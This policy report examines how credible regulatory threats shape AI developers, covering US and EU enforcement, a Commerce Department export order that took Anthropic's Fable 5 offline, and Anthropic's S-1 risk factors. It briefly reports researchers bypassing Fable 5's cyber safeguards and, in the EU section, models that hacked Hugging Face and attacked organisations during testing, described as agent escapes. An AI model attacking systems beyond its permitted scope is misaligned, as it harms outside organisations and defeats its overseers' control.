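Other parts of a decision often cost a company more than the fine. In Apple's case, the European Commission also ordered the company to let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers outside its App Store. Apple announced new terms in June 2025, as its 60-day deadline expired. If it had refused, the Commission could have added daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily revenue, or roughly $50 million a day. Apple appealed against the fine, but it changed its terms when the daily penalties were close.

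### Who would police AI developers in the United States?

No American agency has a general power to license or inspect frontier models. The main bodies that could act have very different powers:

| Body | Powers | Staff and money | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce Department | Tests models with developers' agreement | Up to $10 million to establish its predecessor in 2024 | None |
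| Federal Trade Commission | Investigates and sues over unfair or deceptive practices | Requested $383.6 million and 1,100 staff for 2026, covering most industries | About $53,000 per violation of an order or certain rules |
| State attorneys general | Enforce consumer-protection and other state laws | Varies widely; Texas has about 4,000 staff, many on unrelated work | Varies; $2,500 per violation under California's main unfair-competition law |
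| California's attorney general and emergency services office | The first sues under SB 53; the second receives incident reports | Existing offices with many other duties | $1 million per violation |
| New York's financial services department and attorney general | A new office in the department oversees developers under the RAISE Act; the attorney general sues | The new office can charge developers fees | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

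The Center for AI Standards and Innovation probably has the most relevant technical skill of these bodies, but it has no power to punish anyone. Unlike the EU's AI Office, it cannot make a developer hand over a model for testing. Developers may still cooperate because they want the center's expertise or because they fear what other parts of the government might do.

The FTC can compel companies to produce documents, but it usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. It could penalise Facebook $5 billion because the company was already under an FTC order. In 2021 the Supreme Court also took away the commission's main way of recovering consumers' money directly through the courts. A developer that has never settled with the FTC therefore has less to fear from it than Facebook's penalty suggests.

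Political control also affects what the FTC is likely to do. President Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025, and his executive order that December enlisted the FTC's help against state AI laws. A company could reasonably expect the FTC to pursue cases the White House supports, such as those involving children, and to avoid those the White House opposes.

State attorneys general can obtain large sums. In 2024, after a suit lasting more than two years, Texas won a $1.4 billion settlement from Meta over its collection of facial data without permission. It was the first case the state had brought under a 2009 law, so a statute that has gone unused for years can still become a serious threat when an attorney general decides to enforce it. The eight states suing OpenAI can share the cost of a case that would strain any one of them.

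The maximum fines in the two frontier laws look small beside the companies they cover. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so a $1 million fine would be about 0.0001% of its value. But a state could allege several violations, and a finding that a company had broken its own safety commitments could frighten customers and help people who sue it. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, so its new office has no record yet. If developers respond as the paper mills did, bringing a first case promptly could add more to the law's credibility than raising the maximum fine.

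### How an export order took Fable 5 offline

The most forceful federal action against an AI developer so far used a power that Congress designed for a different purpose. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government vet their most advanced models for up to a month before release. Participation was voluntary, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*.

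Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. They share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells rival models, then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the administration.

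The two sides disagree about what followed. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), former White House AI adviser David Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Sacks compared the capability to an operable cyber weapon. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow technique that had revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

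On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, even if the person was in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access within hours.

The department had sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. The requirement applies immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new rule normally needs. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

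The legal basis was uncertain because it was unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable 5 user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the model's code or weights, the numbers that make it work. In 2016 the department had said that potential access to a technology did not by itself count as its release. The letter also cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

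By then Anthropic and the department were holding daily talks. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that on 26 June the department allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists what the company changed and promised:

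- **A new filter.** It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding.
- **Earlier testing.** Government partners will get expanded access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, before their broad release.
- **Shared information and resources.** Anthropic will report significant misuse to the government quickly and supply staff and computing power for joint research.
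- **A common scale.** Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to rate how serious a bypass of a model's safeguards is.

In his final letter, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to reconsider and to impose the licence requirement again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026) relayed a Reuters report on the letter.

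### What could developers learn from the order?

The order showed that a regulator can act much faster under existing powers than by waiting for a new law. The Commerce Department used a 2018 statute to remove two models from the market in an evening, and a developer that followed only pending bills would have had no warning. By contrast, SB 53 came about a year after the veto of SB 1047, and some provisions of the SAFE AI Act draft would not apply until 18 months after enactment.

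The department's order may also have influenced other companies. On the day the department partly relaxed it, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had asked OpenAI to limit the release. This resembles the spillover among paper mills, although OpenAI might have agreed even if Anthropic's models had stayed online.

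It is less clear what developers learned about safety. In Anthropic's tests, even its much weaker Haiku 4.5 model could reproduce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in minimising the flaw, but others also doubted the order. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability normal for any model that writes secure code. The government never published its evidence, so outsiders cannot determine how dangerous the flaw was.

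The government also reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted speculation that officials had singled out Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged this speculation by welcoming the order as proof that his department had been right to expel the company.

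If developers cannot tell which conduct will trigger a sanction, they may spend their money on political relations. Suppose a developer sees a 20% chance of a sanction that would cost it $1 billion. If officials followed a published safety test, spending $50 million on better safeguards might cut that chance to 5%, an expected saving of $150 million. If officials instead acted on how far they trusted the company, the same safeguards might cut the chance only to 18%, an expected saving of $20 million, while spending $5 million on well-connected lobbyists might cut it to 10%, an expected saving of $100 million.

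Anthropic had reasons to improve its relations with the government. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility could have hurt the company's plans to go public. The cloud-computing analyst David Linthicum told Roytburg that Anthropic would soon have to return to Washington. But giving government testers early access may both please officials and make models safer, so Anthropic's promises alone do not show which motive mattered more.

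The order clearly produced the new filter and probably sped up the rest of the commitments, but it does not deserve credit for all of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on cyber safeguards in the month before launch. Short and Toffel found that facilities under close surveillance were more likely to keep their promises. Government testers will be working alongside Anthropic's staff, so there is some reason to expect the company to keep these commitments.

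The Commerce Department's enforcement pyramid has a broad base of voluntary testing and a severe sanction at the top, but almost nothing between them. An official who finds a moderate flaw must either ask the developer to fix it or shut the model down. Graduated fines or a short, reviewable suspension would let officials respond more proportionately and give developers a better idea of what to expect.

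Anthropic asked for a more predictable system. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute, and later called for strong rules that apply equally to all frontier developers.

### Should agencies govern by threat?

Some scholars think informal threats suit an industry like AI. Wu (2011) argues in *Agency Threats* that they can be better than binding rules when an industry is changing quickly and the facts are unclear. He uses "threat" to mean a warning, whether in a letter, a speech or a private meeting, that an agency may act against a company's current or planned conduct. An agency that writes a rule too early may be stuck with a bad one for years, while an agency that does nothing leaves the public without a say as the industry takes shape.

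Wu's best-known example is a 2004 speech by Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission. Powell told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including customers' freedom to use the applications they chose. The commission later investigated Madison River, a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls, and the company settled for $15,000.

In *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, Brito replies that Wu offers a false choice between writing a rule and doing nothing. An agency that lacks facts can hold workshops, open a formal inquiry, or start writing a rule and stop if it proves unnecessary. The law also allows emergency rules. Brito points out that Powell issued his principles without rulemaking, and that courts later found the commission lacked authority to impose such requirements.

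He also objects that uncertainty makes regulators' threats less reliable. If officials know too little about an industry to write a sensible rule, they may also know too little to decide which conduct to threaten. In another of Wu's examples, the FTC warned retailers that clothes they sold as bamboo might be rayon. Brito found no sign in the letter that the agency had evidence against those retailers. Such a letter can stop lawful sales as easily as unlawful ones, and a retailer that complies will never test the agency's view in court.

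The Fable 5 case gives both Wu and Brito some support. The facts were changing within days, as Wu assumes, and an ordinary rulemaking would have been far too slow. But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation was able to test Fable 5's safeguards, and according to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that both the old and new versions were extraordinarily strong. A few days of testing before the order might have resolved much of the disagreement, which favours Brito.

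Wu's defence also applies less well to the order than to the earlier request to withdraw the model. He defends threats that an agency cannot enforce and a company can therefore ignore, but Anthropic could not ignore an export control. His argument seems strongest for a public warning that states the agency's concern and is replaced by a proper rule once the facts are clearer.

### What officials may not threaten

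The First Amendment limits what American officials can demand, mainly when they use their power against speech. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association claimed that Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial services department, had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because of its support for gun rights. The Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce private companies in order to punish or suppress views they dislike, and that the association had plausibly alleged that Vullo did. Officials may still try to persuade companies. To distinguish persuasion from coercion, courts consider the official's tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company saw a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

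A month later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the court dismissed a challenge to the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies. Two states and five users had sued, but they could not show that official pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removal of their posts. The decision makes it hard for outsiders to challenge informal pressure. The company has a better chance of proving what officials said to it, but it may not want to sue a regulator it will have to deal with for years.

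Anthropic sued over its dispute with the Pentagon. The department wanted to use the company's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from defence work, or invoke an emergency law to force it to provide its models.

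These threats contradicted each other, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue.

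The court temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled in August that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. It cited *Vullo* in rejecting the government's argument that a contract dispute could not involve protected speech. The court also concluded, from the government's own filings, that accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February would not have spared Anthropic the measures. If so, Hegseth's threat lacked the promise that a firm will avoid punishment if it complies, which gives it a reason to do so.

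In September another federal court, the appeals court in Washington, DC, reached a different result, upholding a parallel designation under a separate statute by two votes to one (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The court agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech but found that the failed negotiations, rather than the speech, had led to the designation (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

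The split leaves companies unsure how much protection they have when they criticise an agency while negotiating with it. These cases put fewer limits on a threat to require safety testing or incident reports, if the official has legal authority over the subject and isn't using the demand to punish a company's opinions. Developers could still object that some disclosure rules force them to speak, or that limits on a model's answers restrict speech, as xAI argued in Colorado. A regulator that wants its threat to survive such a challenge has good reason to tie the threat to a specific danger and keep a record of the evidence.

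## Do rules abroad make rules at home more believable?

An American developer operating in Europe may already have to obey a European version of a rule that Congress is still debating. The developer may then adopt one practice everywhere if that costs less than running several. The European rule also gives American lawmakers an example to copy or avoid.

The example set by a foreign law changes the odds of a domestic rule, while the other two effects mainly change what the rule would cost firms. Suppose a proposed American law would require a developer to spend $90 million on safety testing. If European law already requires $80 million of that spending, the American law would add only $10 million. A voluntary measure that cut the chance of the American law by 20 percentage points would then save the developer an expected $2 million, down from $18 million before the European law.

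The developer therefore has less reason to lobby against the American law or to make concessions to avoid it. As a result, rules abroad can make a domestic bill more likely to pass but less useful as a threat.

### What the Brussels Effect predicted

Scholars call the spread of European rules beyond Europe the Brussels Effect, following the legal scholar Anu Bradford. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied the idea to the EU's AI Act, then a proposal. They distinguished a de facto effect, in which companies change the products they offer outside Europe, from a de jure effect, in which other governments adopt similar laws.

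A company is more likely to sell its European version everywhere if the EU market is too big to abandon and separate versions are expensive to maintain. Separate versions are especially expensive when a rule affects an early stage of development, because the company then has to maintain two products from that point on. The decision also depends on whether European rules are stricter than others, whether regulators are competent, and whether customers will tolerate a more expensive or more limited product.

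Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively concluded that both effects were likely for parts of the Act. They expected the de facto effect to be strongest for systems the Act would class as high-risk, such as medical devices and some software for managing workers. They were less certain about general-purpose models, for which the proposal had no specific rules yet. They also thought China was more likely than the United States to copy European law.

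The high-risk rules have not yet taken effect, so the main prediction about them remains untested. General-purpose models are now the better test, because a developer usually trains one model and offers it around the world. If the developer makes that model safer to satisfy European regulators, users elsewhere benefit too. A label on AI-generated images is easier to confine to Europe, because a company can show it only to users there.

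### The AI Act as a series of signals

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Its duties have arrived in stages, and each stage gave developers information about the next:

| Date | Step | What a developer could infer |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | The rules are law, but most duties are still to come |
| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models begin | Developers must comply, but the Commission cannot fine them for another year |
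| November 2025 | The Commission proposes amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI | Even enacted deadlines can move |
| July 2026 | The Omnibus becomes law | High-risk rules slip to December 2027 and August 2028, but enforcement against model developers stays on schedule |
| August 2026 | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models begin | Ignoring the duties can now lead to a fine |

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large cyberattacks and loss of control. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) gives the threshold for these extra duties as 10²⁵ computing operations in training. The threshold in California's SB 53 is ten times that figure.

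In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that describes one way to meet these binding duties. The European Commission's page on *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign and said the Code restricted innovation, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. The leading Chinese developers are not on the list either.

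A signature is weak evidence that a company expected strict enforcement, because the company had to obey the Act either way. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) also reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta's refusal is just as hard to interpret, because Meta may have doubted that the Commission would punish it or preferred to prove its compliance in its own way.

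Companies' conduct in the year before the Commission could fine them is more revealing. In August 2026 the Commission wrote to more than 30 AI companies that had not published the training-data summary or had not answered its informal questions about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some may have had time left, because the Act's deadline for models on the market before August 2025 is August 2027. Still, many companies evidently did not hurry to comply before the duty could be enforced.

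The Omnibus gave developers reasons to doubt the rest of the Act and reasons to believe in it. Niestadt's briefing for the European Parliament, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), mentions late technical standards and delays in choosing national regulators. Companies that had put off preparing for the high-risk rules saved money, like those that waited in Colorado. But Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the same package gave the EU's AI Office wider powers. The package also banned "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, from 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) puts the maximum fine for breaking the ban at 7% of worldwide turnover.

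A developer therefore had good reason to doubt the dates for high-risk systems, but much less reason to doubt the date for general-purpose models.

### What the AI Office can do

The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models. It had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in its compliance team and 38 in its safety team, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, but these depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The unit for the most advanced models had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, published by the Croatian news site tportal.

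*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office's current staff may be enough to investigate a few frontier developers, but they could hardly examine every company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe.

The Office's legal powers are much stronger than its staffing. Like Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, they escalate in steps. Officials begin with informal talks. They can then demand documents, test a model themselves, order the developer to reduce a risk and, in the extreme case, remove the model from the European market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company,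 Alphabet, whereas the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. However, European privacy and digital-markets fines have often been far below their legal limits, so the maximum is a poor predictor of the actual fine.

The Commission can also make a more reliable promise than an American senator. If a developer offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and declare that it sees no grounds for further action. The developer then knows what will satisfy the regulator and can cite a formal decision if officials later ask for more.

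The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Besides the copyright questions, it asked some leading developers how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. A company that does not answer can expect a second request and can be fined for ignoring it.

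The first serious test concerns two incidents from the summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had attacked three organisations during testing. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission followed up by asking both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed.

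Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies. It has not yet fined any developer under the rules on general-purpose models.

The Commission may also have trouble proving a violation, because the Act generally exempts testing that a company does before releasing a model. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. Developers could reasonably lower their estimate of how much the Act covers if the Commission brought a case and lost, and could only guess if it never brought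 one.

The record of the Digital Services Act suggests that the Commission will investigate early but impose fines slowly. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law's main duties taking effect. Cases against TikTok, Meta and others followed, but none of these cases led to a fine in the first year. He argues that the platforms still took the law more seriously. TikTok's withdrawal of its Lite rewards programme supports his argument, though it is only one case. Soares quotes Chloé Touzet of the research group SaferAI, who expects the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years.

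### How American pressure affects European threats

A developer that fears a European fine can ask the American government to oppose it. Suppose the developer sees a 40% chance that the Commission will bring a case, and expects a $300 million fine if it does. Its expected loss is $120 million, so it should spend $80 million on compliance if that would remove the risk. If it believes American threats will halve the chance of a case, its expected loss falls to $60 million, and compliance would cost more than it saves.

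The American government has tried to create this belief. Bertuzzi reported that it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act in July 2026, President Trump responded that the EU was "robbing" American companies and would pay "a very big price," according to Soares.

Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, warned that Washington might treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests, as the Swedish outlet Dagens PS reported in *EU blir världens AI-polis*. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a New York Times investigation that found the Commission's leaders had not decided whether to strengthen regulation, partly because of the geopolitical consequences. The investigation also found that fears about competitiveness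 had slowed the Act's implementation. Those fears would exist without Trump, so the delays are not clear evidence that American pressure worked.

The Google fine is evidence that American pressure on the Commission has limits. The Commission knew that a large fine would anger Trump and imposed it anyway. A month later, it sent its first requests for information under the AI Act. But these requests are much less provocative than a fine, so a developer could still believe that the Commission will keep asking questions but hesitate to punish an American company.

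American officials' willingness to defend a company probably also depends on the subject of the case. The Commerce Department had forced Fable 5 offline over hacking concerns, so American officials would find it awkward to call European questions about hacking a pretext for attacking American business. They could defend a developer more easily in a copyright dispute. Companies may also differ in how much help they can expect. Anthropic spent much of 2026 in court against the Pentagon and had less reason than its rivals to count on the White House.

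Encouraged by the Democrats' victory in November, the Commission has renewed its push for a global AI agreement and hopes that a weakened Trump will be easier to persuade, according to a Financial Times report cited in Uuk's later newsletter. Developers have reason to be cautious about assuming the same. The president still runs foreign policy and much of trade policy, so the election did little to reduce his ability to retaliate.

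### Have European duties reached American law and practice?

The best-known claim of European influence on American AI law concerns California's SB 1047. In *Empires of Exceptionalism*, Lee-Makiyama and Lozano describe the AI Act as a source of inspiration, or even peer pressure, for the state's legislators. They consider it a mistake to follow the Act, because it was a compromise designed for Europe's own legal and political problems. But their comparison of the two texts weakens the claim of influence, because SB 1047 covered only extreme harms from very large models, whereas the AI Act regulates many everyday uses.

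Colorado's original AI law is a better candidate. It placed duties on "deployers" of "high-risk" AI systems, both terms that the EU's AI Act uses. But Colorado replaced the law before it took effect, so companies may have learned mainly that a European approach was hard to sustain in an American state.

SB 53 resembles the European Code of Practice more closely, since under both, developers describe how they manage extreme risks and report serious incidents. Both drew on safety policies that developers had already written, such as Anthropic's 2023 policy, so one need not have copied the other. SB 53's computing threshold matches the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order, not the European figure. The federal FRONTIER Act mainly covers the same subjects as the state laws.

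These results fit Siegmann and Anderljung's doubts about how far American lawmakers would follow Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung also suggested a possible "California Effect", in which state rules shape federal ones, and events have supported that idea more clearly. They thought a worldwide "Washington Effect" unlikely because they did not expect American rules to be stricter than European ones. The order on Fable 5 did have this kind of effect, though it came from an emergency use of export controls rather than an AI law.

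A developer can also cite its compliance with European rules in debates over rules at home. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom and proposed that California treat developers as meeting its requirements if they had signed the European Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI presumably found the Code tolerable, or at least preferred it to another set of duties. The letter is evidence that a foreign rule can make a domestic one less burdensome, but it also shows why a firm may argue that the foreign rule makes the domestic one unnecessary.

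There is less evidence that the Act has changed what developers do worldwide. The European Commission's explanation of its enforcement powers says that most relevant developers are implementing the Code and that the AI Office has held technical talks to improve their practices, but it does not name a practice that changed. Euractiv reports that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, a direct effect of a European duty on an American company. To find a wider effect, researchers would need to compare what signatories did before and after the Code, and separate any changes it caused from those required by SB 53 and the companies' own policies.

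### Paying for news in Australia and Canada

Two laws on paying for news illustrate how one country's threat affects the next country's. In February 2021 Australia passed its News Media Bargaining Code, which lets a minister designate a platform that carries news. A designated platform must bargain with publishers over payment. If they cannot agree, an arbitrator chooses between their final offers, so an unreasonable offer is risky for either side.

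Google had threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia, but it signed deals with large publishers in the days before the vote. Facebook blocked news for about a week and restored it after the government agreed to consider a platform's existing deals before designating it. The government never designated a platform, and the platforms went on to sign more than 30 deals, commonly estimated to be worth over A$200 million a year.

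The minister's power to designate platforms was a backstop, to be used if voluntary action fell short. It was credible because the minister could act without another vote in parliament. The platforms also knew that they could avoid designation by signing deals, because the minister could see whether they had done so. Google had already begun paying some publishers elsewhere, so it might have paid Australian ones something anyway, but the timing of the deals strongly suggests that the law mattered.

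Canada modelled its Online News Act of June 2023 on the Australian law. The Canadian law covered platforms that met its criteria without a minister having to choose them, though they could gain an exemption by making fair deals. Its duties applied only to platforms that made news available. Meta began removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada that August, more than four months before the law came into force. The law changed Meta's conduct early, but left publishers with fewer readers and no payment from Meta.

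Google stayed and agreed that November to pay C$100 million a year. Google and Meta responded to the same law in opposite ways, probably because they valued news differently. A search engine is noticeably worse if it cannot find news, whereas Meta said news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds.

Timing, as well as the design of the laws, may explain why Meta responded differently in Australia and Canada. The two cases happened in different years, and Meta's interest in news was falling. In March 2024 it announced that it would not renew its Australian deals either. Australia's threat had produced contracts that lasted about three years, but by the time they expired the threat was weaker, because Meta had shown in Canada that it was willing to stop carrying news.

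### What can a precedent teach when firms can leave?

A company has more at stake in a foreign dispute than the local payment, because giving in may encourage other countries to pass similar laws. For example, a platform might earn $20 million a year from carrying news in one country and have to pay publishers $60 million. If similar laws elsewhere would cost it $1 billion, and paying would make them 5 percentage points more likely, giving in would have an additional expected cost of $50 million. The platform would then stop carrying news there unless it earned more than $110 million from it, rather than $60 million.

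Copying a successful law can make companies resist it harder. Australia may have been a one-off when Meta signed its deals there, but by the time Canada acted, Meta could see that more countries might adopt similar laws. Lawmakers who assume the rule will work for them because it worked in the first country may overlook how much the company's incentives have changed.

In December 2024, the Australian government responded to the possibility that platforms would remove news to avoid paying publishers. It announced a plan to charge large platforms whether or not they carried news, and to reduce the charge for those that paid publishers. Under such a rule, Meta would have to give up a much larger business than news to avoid paying.

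Withdrawing a service does not always defeat a rule's purpose. Publishers wanted payment, so they lost when Meta removed news. Senators who wanted to keep children away from companion chatbots got much of what they wanted when Character.AI ended open-ended chat for users under 18. Withdrawal protects people less well from the dangers of frontier models. If a developer left Europe, Europeans would lose access to its products, but its models could still attack European computers during a test in California.

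Frontier developers could leave some markets more easily than others. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU and blamed regulatory uncertainty. Withholding them cost Meta much less than closing Facebook there would have. An American developer would find it far harder to leave the United States, where it has most of its staff and many of its largest customers. Meta's exit from Canadian news therefore suggests that a firm may withdraw a minor feature if a small country regulates it, but it gives developers little reason to doubt that a US federal law would bind them.

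## What do AI developers' own filings, policies and political spending reveal?

A frontier developer cannot easily leave the United States, so it has to form some view of what American lawmakers will do. Developers rarely publish their estimates of a bill's chances, but their securities filings, explanations of safety policy changes and political spending are all evidence of what they expect. This evidence is imperfect because lawyers write the filings to avoid lawsuits, developers write the policy explanations to justify their decisions, and donors seldom explain what they hope to get.

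### How to read a risk factor

Before a company first sells shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement called an S-1, which lists "risk factors" that could hurt investors. Investors can sue over an important omission or false statement in an S-1 without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The finance professor Jay Ritter says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks.

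A company's mere mention of regulation is therefore weak evidence that it expects strict rules. Suppose that 95% of companies that expect strict rules mention regulation in their filings, but so do 90% of companies that don't. A reader who initially put the chance that a company expects strict rules at 50% would raise it only to about 51% after seeing the mention. If a more specific statement appeared in the filings of 30% of companies that expect strict rules and 10% of those that don't, reading it would raise the chance from 50% to 75%.

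The tense of a warning can also show whether the harm it describes has already happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook for warning that someone might misuse users' data when the company already knew that someone had. Lawyers therefore have good reason to write "has" instead of "may" once the harm has occurred.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in the S-1 that Anthropic published on 26 October 2026. The newsletter thezvi read the document closely and found much of it repetitive boilerplate. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company wrote little about the risks to people other than investors. Risk factors cover shareholders' losses, so a rule that would protect the public at little cost to the company might hardly appear in them.

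Most of the federal actions that Anthropic named involve the executive branch. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the Pentagon's supply chain risk label, the possible return of export controls, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the White House's framework for examining models before release. Anthropic also warned that its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom could attract antitrust scrutiny. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) includes possible nationalisation among the political risks.

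Anthropic had to withdraw two models in June, so this emphasis is unsurprising. But it suggests that someone trying to understand the company's worries should follow agencies as closely as bills.

Anthropic also told investors that its positions on AI policy could expose it to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action." It might face enforcement that a rival in a similar position would not. The possibilities it listed include investigations, licensing restrictions and visa decisions against its staff. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas* notes that the filing does not show that the government has taken any visa action.

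Parts of this warning describe things that had already happened. Anthropic wrote that its public positions "have attracted" criticism from influential political figures. According to extracts in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026), it also wrote that regulators "have" used its disclosures as a basis for closer scrutiny or stricter requirements than less transparent competitors face. Lyon and Maxwell similarly argued that regulators may demand more from greener firms. The extracts give no example of regulators doing this to Anthropic, but the company's lawyers had a reason to be careful about saying it had already happened.

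If Anthropic is right, a transparent developer has another reason to support disclosure laws such as SB 53, which also bind its less transparent competitors.

Anthropic told investors that it expects to continue its advocacy and its support for political organisations, and that the rules it favours could raise its costs and slow its growth. A company that keeps asking for rules after giving investors that warning probably wants at least some of them. But Anthropic's reputation for safety also helps it win business customers, so the advocacy may pay for itself even if no law passes.

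### An accident at somebody else's company

Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring "sweeping regulatory responses", even if Anthropic's own models caused no harm. This is more useful than a general warning about regulation because it identifies an event that Anthropic thinks could make regulation more likely.

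It also implies that any single developer has limited control over the threat. Suppose there are five developers, and each has an independent 5% chance a year of an incident bad enough to bring sweeping rules. The chance of at least one such incident in a given year is about 23%. If one developer eliminated its own risk, that chance would fall only to about 19%. If all five halved their risks, it would fall to about 12%.

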